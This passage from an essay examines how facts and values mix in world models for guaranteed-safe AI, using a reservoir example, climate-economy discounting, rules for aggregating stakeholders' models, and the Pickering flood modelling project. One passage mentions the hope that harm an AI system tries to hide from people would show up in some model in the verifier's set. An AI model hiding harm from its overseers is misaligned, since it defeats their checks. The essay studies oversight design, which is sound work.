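The difference can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose the specification allows a 1% chance of breaking the villagers' limit, and one theory of the river puts the chance under policy C at 0.2% while another puts it at 1.4%. The verifier rejects C. Someone who gave the theories equal weight would put the chance at 0.8% and accept C.

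Worst-case reasoning is easy to defend when the danger is a burst dam or a larger catastrophe, but harder to defend for a trade-off between water bills and fish, where too much caution also harms people. Stakeholders could choose the decision rule themselves if the specification stated it openly, and the guaranteed-safe framework seems to allow this.

### Choosing what to predict

Rudner, Jeffrey and Betz mostly argue about how firmly scientists may assert a prediction, but the villagers complain that nobody predicted anything about their river. A hydrologist can widen her range for dry days only if the model includes the river. If it doesn't, no preference stated in the model's terms can distinguish two policies that differ only in what they do to the river.

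Defenders of value-free science never claimed that the choice of questions was neutral. Betz says moral or political values can help determine detailed research questions without undermining the ideal. Rudner doesn't base his case against the ideal on the choice of problems, because his opponents could say that this choice comes before the science begins. A hydrologist could therefore fully meet Betz's standard while answering only the company's questions.

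Rudner's paper also discusses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that choosing a language for talking about the world is a practical decision, and that questions of fact arise only once we have a language in which to state them. Rudner compares Carnap's practical questions to the question of whether the United States should have a Democratic or a Republican administration. On this view, the choice of a meta-ontology depends partly on what people want to do with it. W. V. Quine rejected Carnap's sharp line between choosing a language and discovering facts, but Quine's position makes neutrality harder to achieve, because he thought practical considerations also bear on ordinary scientific hypotheses.

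### How priorities get into climate models

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2012 that priorities also affect the probabilities a model produces for the things it does include. As Parker reconstructs his argument, climate scientists often estimate uncertainty by running many models and seeing how widely the projections vary. This spread depends on earlier choices about which physical processes to add and how to simplify them. Evidence often leaves these choices open, and Winsberg thinks social values then help to settle them. For example, modellers put more effort into getting surface temperature and drought right than into the average height of the 200-millibar pressure surface, because far more people care about droughts.

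Even the order in which developers add processes to a model can matter, because one added years ago can limit how they represent the next. Winsberg argues that nobody can correct for all these choices afterwards, because many people made them, sometimes over decades, and their effects are tangled together.

Parker has two good replies. Developers may settle an open question for reasons that have little to do with social values. They may already have code for one process, know more about it, or want to keep up with a leading group that has included it. She also points out that coarse estimates are less sensitive to such choices. A small change in the models will alter a probability of 0.72 but may well leave the IPCC's estimate at "likely".

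These replies weaken Winsberg's claim about how much social values affect climate projections, but they help less in the village example. If the modellers leave out the river because they have no code for it, the villagers are no better off than if the modellers had thought fishing unimportant. A coarse estimate of flood damage also gives no information about fish.

Parker and Winsberg's later joint paper, *Values and Evidence* (2018), argues that priorities in model development can influence the conclusions people draw when they use a model in place of background knowledge. They don't think this makes wishful thinking especially likely, but they warn that it could be harmful in some cases. The reservoir example suggests one such case. If the hydrologists spend twenty years refining the flood model and add the river in the last month, their ranges will probably be narrow for floods and wide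 for the river. The company would then get more precise answers to its questions than the villagers would, even though nobody had slanted the forecast.

Davidad's version-control system might help with Winsberg's problem of lost history. If modellers recorded why they made each choice, a later reviewer could at least find the choices that lacked a scientific reason and rerun the model with some alternatives. Working out how thousands of choices interact would still be very hard.

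### A climate-economy model

Economists have been arguing for decades about how to separate facts from values in models that link the climate to the economy. One of the best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed. It combines a simple climate model with a simple model of the world economy and searches for the policy that gives the greatest total welfare:

W = Σₜ Lₜ × u(cₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ

Here Lₜ is the world's population in year t, cₜ is average consumption per person and u converts consumption into welfare. The number ρ determines how much less welfare counts for each year we have to wait for it. Another number, η, is part of u and determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the annual discount rate on future consumption is roughly

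r = ρ + ηg

The *Stern Review* (2006), which Nicholas Stern led for the UK government, set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

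Nordhaus ran DICE with his own numbers and with Stern's, without changing how the climate responds to emissions. The best carbon price for 2015 was about $35 per tonne of carbon with his numbers and about $360 with Stern's.

An easy remedy is to let the stakeholders choose ρ and η. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something close to this in 2023, when it published three central estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020: $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. These are conditional claims of the kind Betz describes, because readers can choose the rate.

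DICE makes the remedy harder, because it also uses ρ and η to work out how much people will save. Nordhaus chose his ρ and η to fit the returns that investors get, and objected that Stern's didn't. When he kept Stern's low ρ but raised η enough to match the market, the best carbon price fell back to about $36. The two disagree about which side of the division of labour the discount rate belongs on. Nordhaus thinks it should fit a fact about the economy, whereas Stern treats it mainly as an ethical question about how much to care for future people.

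In *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* (2012), Goulder and Williams distinguish the rate at which markets trade present goods against future ones from a rate that expresses how society values them. With this distinction, economists could estimate the market rate while stakeholders debated the social rate.

The damage function, which converts warming into lost output, mixes facts and values in another way. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), Martin Weitzman compared a function like Nordhaus's with one of his own. If T is the warming in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost is

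Nordhaus's form: 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

Weitzman's form: 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus's form | Output lost, Weitzman's form |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The functions differ enormously at 6°C but almost agree at 2°C, so evidence from small amounts of warming is little help in choosing between them. Hedging handles this disagreement well, because the experts can put both functions in the model and let stakeholders decide how much weight to give the more pessimistic one.

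Both functions return a share of output, and hedging doesn't change that. For them to cover deaths and lost species, somebody has to put a price on these before they reach the model. Doctors and demographers can estimate how many people will die in heatwaves, but they can't work out from their data how many dollars of output a death should equal. One common method uses what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which tends to be less in poor countries because people there have less money. A stakeholder who thinks every death should count equally can't undo this, since nobody can recover the number of deaths from a figure like 2.1%. She also can't ask for extra weight on losses to the poor, because DICE records only the world's average consumption.

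Modellers also have to decide which technologies to treat as available. In its 2014 report on mitigation, the IPCC compared the cost of keeping greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million under different assumptions. Ruling out carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, raised the median cost by 138%. Limiting bioenergy raised it by 64%, and phasing out nuclear power raised it by only 7%. In many models, the target couldn't be met under some of these limits.

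Engineers are the right people to ask whether carbon capture will work, but a country's decision to turn farmland over to fuel crops depends partly on what its people want. If the modellers assume the country will do this, a planner looking for the cheapest policy may rely on those crops before anyone has asked the farmers. Stakeholders therefore have an interest in the list of possible actions as well as the list of outcomes.

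### Which choices experts can make alone

Experts can reasonably decide how much water a given release sends past the village, how carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere, and whether an equation fits the data. They may be wrong, but a vote wouldn't help. They can also choose the width of a range if they state the standard they used and someone checks whether a stricter standard would change the result.

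Stakeholders need expert help to decide which outcomes and actions to include in the model, which baseline to measure harm against, how to value a death and how much weight to give the future, because they need to know what each option would cost and whether anyone could model it. If a village asks for the model to include every fish, for example, a hydrologist should explain whether that is feasible and what it would cost.

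Standards of evidence are still in dispute. Betz thinks careful hedging can keep values out of the findings, while Douglas and Steele think some value judgement always remains. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, takes a middle position, that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims but shouldn't expect to eliminate it. *Values Bias and Replicability* takes another option from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a scientific community adopts a convention so that its members don't have to choose a standard each time. Stakeholders could debate a convention once, which is much less work than debating every edit. But a single convention for floods, fish and belt buckles would bring back the conflict between Jeffrey's physician and his veterinarian, so the world model would probably need several.

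For the choices that experts can't make alone, *Scientific Models and Decision Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) calls for strategies to manage value judgements in modelling, possibly including public participation. One practical test of such a strategy is whether a stakeholder can change a value judgement without asking a modeller to change the model. She can choose among the three discount rates in the Environmental Protection Agency's figures, but if she wants DICE to count every death equally, she first has to persuade a modeller to add deaths to the model.

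## What happens when stakeholders hold different models

A stakeholder who can't persuade the modellers to change their model might bring her own. Davidad's answer in Kolly and Segerie's annex allows for this, since the architecture would collect stakeholders' differing world models and then search for a bargain. The villagers below the reservoir could hire a hydrologist to write a model that includes their river, without needing anyone at the water company to accept a change to the company's model.

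Competing models can coexist in the Gaia Network because each user can choose a different one. But the reservoir has only one set of gates, so the village and the company must share one policy. Davidad's proposal suggests two ways to settle on it. The verifier could put every stakeholder's model in the credal set and require the policy to be safe under each one. Alternatively, stakeholders could judge policies by their own models while a solver searches for a compromise.

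### Requiring safety under every model

Kolly and Segerie expect the world model to be more like a collection of models than a single one, because many sciences have competing theories. A credal set is attractive when the theories belong to stakeholders, because nobody has to decide how much more credible the company's hydrologist is than the village's.

There is also a safety argument for keeping several models. A commenter summarising the plan under davidad's post described the hope that any harm an AI system tried to hide from people would show up in at least one model in the set. The village's model could therefore expose a danger that every expert had missed.

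Now suppose the specification limits the chance of a mass death of fish to 1% a year. For a new policy, the company's model puts the chance at 0.2%, a university's at 0.5% and the village's at 4%. If M is the set of models and P_m(H) is the chance of harm in model m, the policy passes when

max P_m(H) ≤ 0.01, taking the maximum over every m in M

The maximum is 4%, so the policy fails. Adding a fourth model could raise the maximum but never lower it, so it could make the safety bound harder to meet but never easier. Anyone with the right to add models can therefore veto a policy, unless someone with the right to exclude models keeps theirs out.

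Submitting ten more models with a 0.1% estimate wouldn't help the company, and neither would submitting a blend of its model and the village's, because the village's model, with its 4% estimate, would still be in the set. The company can get this policy approved only by having the village's model removed.

The company can also use this veto. It could submit a model in which keeping the river flowing creates a 3% chance that homes run out of water. If the specification limits that risk to 1% as well, the villagers' favourite policy also fails. There may then be no policy that passes, and the outcome depends on how the reservoir is run in the meantime. If the company continues its present routine, the deadlock favours whoever prefers that routine.

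Extra models have a less predictable effect when a planner ranks policies by their worst case instead of applying a limit. Suppose policy A is worth 5 under one model and 4 under another, while policy B is worth 6 and 3. A has the better worst case. But if someone adds a model in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, B has the better worst case. A stakeholder who wants B therefore only has to add a model in which both policies do badly and A does slightly worse.

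The commenter noted that the set of models has to be large enough to catch hidden harms but small enough that some useful policies still pass. He thought that if this was possible, someone should be able to show it in a toy example, and he reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list. But a toy example written by one careful team would not show how well the method works when stakeholders add models to block each other.

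### Deciding which models to admit

Davidad's post describes a system for recording where people "agree to disagree", but gives no rule for deciding whose models go into the set. An obvious candidate is to select models by how well they fit the data. The verifier could drop any model that gives the historical records less than, say, a twentieth of the probability that the best-fitting model gives them.

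This rule works slowly for rare events. Suppose the three figures for the reservoir also applied to past years, and no mass death of fish has ever occurred. After n years, the ratio of the probability of this record under the village's model to its probability under the company's is

(0.96 / 0.998)ⁿ

This ratio takes 78 years to fall below 1/20. If the fish had died in just one of those years, the two models would fit the record about equally well, because the village's model makes a die-off in any given year 20 times as likely as the other model does.

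Old records are even less useful for evaluating a new policy. The models may give the same results for everything that has happened under the present routine and differ only in their predictions about the new policy. If so, they fit the data equally well, however long the records are.

For the same reason, the rule can't stop a determined objector. Someone could copy the company's model and add one line that makes the dam collapse under policy A. The copy would fit the past data as well as the original. Reviewers could give less weight to models with unexplained extra lines, as Bayesian induction does when its prior favours simpler theories. But an honest hydrologist might also add one line, to make fish stop spawning when the flow falls below a level nobody has yet observed. Telling the two apart takes knowledge of fish and dams, so the decision goes back to expert reviewers.

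The company also owns most of the gauges. A rule that admits only models with a good record would favour the stakeholder who chose what to measure, unless the villagers had time and money to collect data first.

Other rules leave part of the problem unsolved. Requiring a qualified sponsor for each model would exclude the collapsing-dam model, but it would also exclude villagers who can't find a sponsor. Limiting each stakeholder to one model would stop anyone from flooding the verifier, but a single model is enough for a veto. The verifier could also follow Betz's advice about hedging and report all three figures without a verdict. Stakeholders would then see that the policy meets the limit in two of the three models and could consider this when they vote on deployment.

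A gentler approach is to reduce the influence of implausible models without excluding them. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who considers models outside the plausible set but penalises each one according to its statistical distance from that set, so an extreme model has less influence than one close to the experts' views. Someone still has to choose the plausible models and the size of the penalty.

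### Letting stakeholders judge by their own models

Davidad's post doesn't specify whose model the bargaining solver would use to value each policy. If stakeholders have brought their own models, the solver could use each stakeholder's model to value policies for that stakeholder, who would then supply the probabilities as well as the values. The villagers' model includes the river, so policy A would be worth less to them because it dries the river, even if the company's model leaves the river out.

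The Nash solution is the Pareto-optimal policy with the largest product of stakeholders' gains over having no agreement. Sometimes that policy is a lottery over decisions. Turan and colleagues describe a two-stage method that lists the Pareto-optimal decisions and then chooses a probability for each. Davidad suggests taking the lottery's random numbers from a public source that anyone can check.

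Bargaining avoids the one-sided effect of worst-case checking because a pessimistic model changes only its owner's estimates. The villagers can still refuse any deal they expect to leave them worse off than no agreement.

Differences in belief can even help people reach a deal. Suppose a policy saves the company £100,000 a year but would cost the village £2m in any year when the river dries up. The company puts the chance of that at 1% and the village at 20%. If the company promises to pay the village £2.1m whenever the river dries up, it expects to pay £21,000 a year and still gain £79,000. The village expects to come out £20,000 a year ahead. If the village is right about the risk, only the company will lose money.

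### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Other deals look just as good to both sides but are bad for both. Suppose a policy fixes the summer's water releases in spring. Ann, who fishes, gives a wet summer a probability of 0.9, while Bob, who farms, gives it 0.1. The table shows what each would gain or lose compared with the present routine, in thousands of pounds.

| | Wet summer (state 1) | Dry summer (state 2) | Own expectation |
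|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |
| Bob | −3 | +1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both expect to gain £600, so both want the policy. The Nash product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with zero for the present routine, so the solver will choose it too. But together they will lose £2,000 whatever the weather.

When people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons, Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015). In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they think it will end a way of life they consider backward. Others treasure that way of life and think the bridge will bring a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason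 to build it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give another example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure he will win. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six, or about 83%. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should stop it.

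Mongin separates the idea that unanimous preferences are compelling from the democratic idea that decisions are legitimate because the people made them. If Ann and Bob vote for the reservoir policy after seeing the table, their votes may give the company permission to run it, but their expected gains still aren't evidence that the policy does any good.

A solver could look for cases like this by checking whether everyone's expected gain is positive at any single probability. This test doesn't require anyone to decide who is right about the weather. If p is the probability of a wet summer, Ann's expected gain is 4p − 3 and Bob's is 1 − 4p. Ann gains only if p is above 3/4 and Bob only if it is below 1/4, so the policy fails because no value of p benefits both. The company's promise to pay if the river is dry passes, because both sides would gain if the chance of that were 1%.

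### Why one set of beliefs and values is hard to construct

The solver could avoid the problem by using one set of beliefs and values for the group, with a single probability for a wet summer and fixed weights for Ann's and Bob's gains. It would then judge every policy by the group's expected utility. Economists have proved that, except in special cases, this conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences.

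In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They prove that if the procedure for combining beliefs respects unanimity and the whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, then the procedure for combining beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that one member's beliefs become the group's.

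Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, works with the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person maximises expected utility using personal probabilities. Mongin requires the group's preferences to obey the same axioms. He also assumes some minimal agreement among the members, and that their probabilities or utilities are affinely independent. This means that nobody's can be written as a combination of the others', with weights adding up to one. The result depends on which version of the Pareto principle the group has to follow:

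- Under the weaker versions, the group must respect unanimous indifference or unanimous strict preference. Some form of dictatorship follows, in which the group takes its probabilities or its utilities from one member.
- Under the strong version, the group must also prefer a policy that someone strictly prefers and nobody opposes. No procedure can do this unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

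The case of Ann and Bob gives a feel for why. Let w be the weight on Ann's gains and 1 − w the weight on Bob's. The group's expected gain from the policy is

w(4p − 3) + (1 − w)(1 − 4p)

If the group averages the two probabilities and sets p at 0.5, the result is −1 for every w, so the group rejects a policy that both members want. If it adopts Ann's probability of 0.9, it accepts the policy only when w is above about 0.81. To accept the policy, the group must adopt beliefs close to Ann's and mostly ignore Bob's gains, or do the reverse.

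A bargaining solver is still possible. Nash bargaining multiplies the gains that each person calculates using their own probabilities, so it doesn't require a single set of beliefs for the group. It can respect every unanimous preference without a dictator, but doing so means approving Ann and Bob's policy.

Mudekereza's planner instead wants one utilitarian ranking of policies that also guards against the possibility that everyone's beliefs are wrong. Mudekereza finds that although she is allowed to blend people's beliefs, she always adopts one individual's. A blend would be fragile because it would have to change with the policy she was considering. Blending becomes possible again if people's tastes differ and some of them share at least one belief. The planner picks the belief that maximises welfare, whereas worst-case checking uses the most pessimistic one. Both results should still discourage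 stakeholders who hope that robust methods will give everyone's model some influence. In the fish example, the village's 4% determines the outcome, and the other two figures could be anything below 4% without changing it.

### Relaxing the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the Pareto condition to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on, such as a bet on a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a linear combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities are a linear combination of individuals' utilities.

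Ann and Bob disagree about the weather, so the group no longer has to follow their agreement on the policy. With equal weights, the group sets the probability of a wet summer at 0.5 and rejects the policy. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Gilboa and colleagues note that it even allows one person to have all the weight, unless further conditions rule that out.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each person hold a set of probabilities, much like a credal set. Someone unambiguously prefers one policy to another if the first has the higher expected utility under every probability in their set. If society has to respect unanimous preferences of this kind, it may use only probabilities that lie in everyone's set. The paper's example is a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming is between 10% and 50%, and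 the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission may then use only probabilities between 40% and 50%.

If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle, which applies only when everyone values the possible outcomes the same way. Society may then use any weighted average of probabilities that somebody finds plausible, here anything from 10% to 60%.

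These two principles have opposite effects on a safety check. Suppose a policy is acceptable only if the chance of 4°C is at most 55%. The policy passes if the Commission checks only the overlap, where the highest figure is 50%, but fails if the Commission checks the whole range, which goes up to 60%. Adding another government can only make the whole-range check stricter and, as long as some overlap remains, can only make the overlap check more lenient. Guaranteed-safe proposals check the whole range, which is safer but creates the veto.

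Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, wants the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. He therefore combines values linearly but beliefs geometrically. To combine beliefs geometrically, the group raises each person's probabilities to the power of that person's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to one. The table applies each method to the three figures for the fish, with equal weights where a method needs them and with harm and no harm as the only possible outcomes.

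| Method | Chance of harm | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4% | No |
| Linear average | 1.57% | No |
| Geometric average | 0.74% | Yes |
| Overlap | None, because the figures differ | No answer |

With the same three models, the policy passes or fails depending on the method, so whoever chooses the method has as much influence on this policy as whoever writes the models.

Combining only people's conclusions can also waste evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say no and someone who drew a black ball will say yes, because the other ball was probably black. If both say no, both drew white balls and the number is even, but any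 average of their answers is still no. They would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers.

The same could happen if two villagers had each seen one warning sign. Letting stakeholders examine one another's models and evidence before any solver combines them would help. The duellists might then call off their fight, and Ann and Bob might look up the rainfall records. But shared beliefs may not prevent every case of spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people whose beliefs are too imprecise to rank every policy. They find that a unanimity principle that also covers unexpressed opinions can lead to spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same set of probabilities.

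### Reasons to misreport a model

So far the stakeholders have been honest. Now suppose the village believes the chance of a mass fish die-off is 0.6%, which is within the limit, but opposes the policy for other reasons. Under worst-case checking, it can report 4% instead. If this blocks the policy, nobody will observe the policy's effect on the fish, which might have exposed the exaggeration.

Linear averaging makes this only slightly harder. With the other figures at 0.2% and 0.5%, the village has to report more than 2.3% to push the average over the limit. The company can do little to offset this, because reporting 0% instead of 0.2% lowers the average by less than 0.07 percentage points. Under geometric averaging, however, the company can make the group's figure zero by reporting a chance of exactly zero, whatever the village reports, because the figures are multiplied together.

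People may also misreport how sure they are. Under worst-case checking, a stakeholder who wants to block a policy can claim to be very uncertain, since a wider range of possibilities includes worse ones. If society uses only the overlap between people's sets of beliefs, stakeholders gain influence by sounding certain. Danan and colleagues point out that anyone with a single precise belief and some weight forces that belief on everyone else. Mudekereza's planner also gives more weight to people with smaller sets of beliefs. He presents this as respect for their confidence, but it would also reward people for overstating it.

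In a bargain, a false model can win money. Suppose a policy saves the company £1m a year and the village honestly expects to lose £200,000. If both sides value money equally and get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution sets the compensation t, in millions of pounds, to maximise

(1 − t)(t − 0.2)

The compensation is £600,000, which leaves each side £400,000 better off. If the village submits a more pessimistic model with an expected loss of £600,000, the compensation rises to £800,000 and the village's true gain to £600,000. The company can also gain by submitting a model in which it saves less. If it claims to save only £500,000 while the village claims to lose £600,000, the solver will find no deal, and the two sides will miss out on a combined £800,000 a year.

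One remedy is to pay stakeholders for accurate predictions. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened receives a score of ln q, and honest reporting maximises the expected score. But the incentive can be tiny for rare events. If the village believes 0.6% and reports 4%, its expected score falls by only about 0.023. At £1,000 a point, the lie costs the village an expected £23 a year, far less than the compensation. The company could raise the stakes, but a poor village might then be unable to risk an honest mistake. If the policy is never used, there is also no result to score.

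An open model gives other people more to check than a number alone. If the village's 4% figure depends on how warm the water gets, the company's hydrologist can question the model's temperature equation or measure the temperature under the present routine. These checks can expose an exaggeration without anyone having to wait to see whether the fish die, provided the two sides measure some of the same things.

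### Models with no variables in common

Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) considers a zoning policy for Berkeley, California, where people's models range from "Berkeley should never change" to complex quantitative projections. The essay suggests that selecting participants by lot, as for a jury, could help with the number of stakeholders and their reluctance to specify policy preferences, but it treats the clash between models as a deeper problem. It expresses the hope that people will first explain their models "in all their incommensurability", and only then look for common ground where they need it.

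All the theorems above assume that everyone has beliefs about the same states of the world. Suppose instead that the company's model contains only water levels, pipes and costs, while the village's contains only fish, boats and festivals. The limit on fish deaths then can't be required to hold in every model, because the company's model has no fish. The verifier could check each limit only in the models that can express it, but each party's model would then no longer affect the results for things it leaves out, such as fish for the company and pipes for the village.

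To predict what a policy will do, each stakeholder's model must still represent both the policy's observations and its actions, because the policy chooses actions in response to observations. If the company's policy releases less water whenever a rain gauge reads low, the village's model must include the gauge as well as the gates, but it can leave out the company's costs.

With this much in common, the stakeholders can bargain. Each model produces a value for each policy, and the Nash solution doesn't require these values to be in the same units, so nobody has to decide how many festivals are worth a burst pipe. If the village multiplied all its values by 100, every Nash product would be 100 times as large and the same policy would be chosen.

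The solver can't check the deal for spurious unanimity, though. Showing that no single probability made both Ann and Bob better off required knowing that their probabilities were for the same event, a wet summer. If Ann's model covers fish and Bob's covers crops, and neither includes rain, both may welcome the policy without anyone noticing that they are counting on opposite weather.

Linking the models at a few points may be enough. For the reservoir, the two hydrologists could agree on a range for how much water reaches the village at each gate setting, and both models could use that range. The village's model would still include fish and festivals, and the company's would still include pipes. If the company predicted a flow that was impossible in the village's model, they could settle the disagreement by measuring the flow with a gauge.

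## What participatory modelling has shown

People in a similar position to the invented villagers below the reservoir have helped build real models. In 2007 and 2008, eight residents of the area around Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, worked with academics on models of the streams that flood it. Researchers call this participatory modelling, and they have used it for rivers, farmland, city planning and company strategy. The models in these projects were much smaller than the world models in guaranteed-safe proposals and didn't have to support a formal safety guarantee, but the projects give some idea of what non-specialists can change in a model when its builders involve them.

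### Stages at which people can enter

"Participation" can mean anything from choosing the question to commenting on the answer. In a flood model, people could take part in six stages:

1. Choosing the problem, such as whether to study walls in the town or the land upstream.
2. Choosing the variables, such as whether to include weeds on the riverbank.
3. Choosing the structure, meaning the equations that connect the variables.
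4. Setting the parameters, which are the numbers in those equations, such as how much the weeds slow the water.
5. Choosing the scenarios, such as a dam of a certain height in a certain place.
6. Using the results to decide what to do.

Early modelling choices limit later ones. People invited just to choose scenarios can try out dams only if the model includes them. In most of the experiments on eliciting preferences, participants joined even later and weighed results that researchers had already decided to measure.

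Some projects involve stakeholders at the beginning and the end but not in the middle. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a project on the Baixo Guadiana river basin in Portugal. Fifty-seven stakeholder representatives came to the first workshop, where they defined the problem and began to sketch a model. Seventeen came to the second and designed a model with 91 variables. The researchers then wrote the equations, set the parameters and tested the model alone, before twenty representatives met to discuss how different policies performed in it.

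The equations can undo the influence participants gained by choosing the variables. Suppose a fisherman gets fish numbers included in the model, with an arrow showing that they depend on the river's flow. If the researchers then make the effect of flow on fish tiny, every policy will appear harmless to fish in the model, and he is unlikely to see why from a chart of the results.

### The Ryedale Flood Research Group

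Pickering had flooded several times since 1999. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had proposed a £6.7m flood defence scheme for the town. The scheme never ranked high enough for government funding, and residents disagreed about whether it was a good idea.

The Agency commissions engineering consultants to model local flood risk. *Virtual Engineering* (Landström, Whatmore and Lane, 2011) describes the consultants' work as a form of engineering aimed at solving a client's problem. In Pickering, earlier studies had considered and rejected storing water upstream. *Making Space for People* (Ryedale Flood Research Group, 2008) reports that these studies used models that could represent only a large reservoir, and placed it on a tributary that contributed relatively little to the town's floods.

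A team of university researchers tried another arrangement, called a competency group, in which academics and residents would investigate the flooding together for a year. According to Durham University's *Competency Groups*, the aim was to "slow down" reasoning so that everyone could see how experts and residents each framed the problem. Research councils funded the work, which mattered to the residents because they wanted to know that the team was independent of the Agency.

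The team put up notices asking for five local people. Nineteen replied, only two of them before a severe flood on 25 June 2007. The researchers met thirteen in person, for at least an hour and a half each, and eventually recruited eight. The researchers asked the eight to take part as individuals, not as representatives of any organisation. Five academics, including two flood modellers, and a facilitator, Sue Bradley, joined them. The group held six formal meetings, and only two residents ever missed one. Between meetings, Bradley visited each member to ask how the last one had gone.

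The modellers arrived planning to use a physics-based program called CRUM2D to test whether helping more rain soak into the land would reduce the flood peak. Residents brought photographs, maps and documents. *Flood apprentices* (Whatmore and Landström, 2011) explores the role of such objects. At the second meeting, the group adjusted the Agency's flood maps from memory and marked places where something might be done. The two ideas that stood out were holding water back behind small dams upstream and clearing vegetation and silt from the rivers.

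CRUM2D couldn't represent small dams, but the modellers had also written a simple teaching tool that simulated an inch of rain falling on wet ground and traced where the water went. They extended this tool to include bunds, low earth banks that let a stream through until it reaches a certain flow and then hold back the rest. At the third meeting, members tried the tool on laptops, where they could place bunds, set their heights, see the effect on the flow through the town and get a rough estimate of the cost.

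Participants pointed out things that no standard flood model contained, such as which tributary carried most of the water, which farmland could be flooded for two or three days without ruining the silage, and where the railway might get in the way. After this meeting the modellers dropped CRUM2D and concentrated on the bund model. One of them told Landström and colleagues that they had let the group frame the scientific question instead of relying on his own view of what was important.

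To model the effects of clearing rivers, the group used an existing program, HEC-RAS, which needs a number for how much the bed and banks slow the water. The group estimated these numbers by comparing a resident's photographs of stretches of river with a standard book of pictures. When members varied the numbers and the height of the river bed, they found that both vegetation and silt could add quite significantly to local flood risk.

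Residents also helped to check the bund model. Some older reports by consultants appeared to contradict its assumptions about the size of the 2007 flood. When the modellers raised this with the group, residents explained that a farmer had altered the stretch of river on which the consultants had based their estimates. A reviewer could not have learned this from the model's equations.

The residents therefore influenced all six stages, although they didn't write the code. Their biggest effect was the change of model, which depended on two scientists being willing to set aside months of preparation. The change also drew professional criticism from some hydrologists at an international conference, who objected that such models should contain only knowledge based on physics. A modeller with a deadline or a sceptical employer might well have kept CRUM2D and told the group that small dams were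 outside the project's scope.

### What happened to the small dams

In October 2008 the group reported that a few small, well-placed bunds could significantly reduce flooding in Pickering. Most members held this view, and all agreed that the idea deserved further study. About 200 people came to a public event where the group demonstrated the model, which had not yet been through conventional scientific validation. The research had cost less than £110,000. Local newspapers put earlier spending on flood options for the town at more than £750,000, but the comparison is a little unfair because the group didn't have to design anything a contractor could build.

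A local partnership then won government support for a scheme called Slowing the Flow. Forest Research's *Report on the Development of the Large Flood Storage Bund* (2015) records what became of the bunds:

- The Agency first designed two fairly large ones, at a cost of £1.15m. In 2011, new modelling showed that the public would be at risk if they failed, so they had to be able to withstand a 1-in-10,000-year flood. This raised the cost to £3.2m.
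- The Agency then reconsidered the group's idea of many small bunds, but there weren't enough suitable sites, partly because of protected habitats.
- A plan for fewer small bunds combined with other measures also failed. Engineers found that it might not protect the town well enough, and that proposed safety rules would probably treat the bunds as a chain of reservoirs, which would make them unaffordable.
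- The partnership finally built one large bund. The whole project cost about £3.2m.

The group had anticipated some of this. Its 2008 report lists the risk of a bund failing among the members' concerns and quotes participants who mentioned wildlife and the national park. But the group left these concerns out when it helped choose the bund tool's variables, so the tool's results reflected only water levels and rough costs.

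This did little harm in an exploratory tool, because its users could keep their worries in mind. A planner searching a world model would use only what is in the model, so it would have recommended the small bunds. The designers of a world model could therefore ask participants to list everything they discussed but did not model, and have someone review the list before the verifier certifies a policy.

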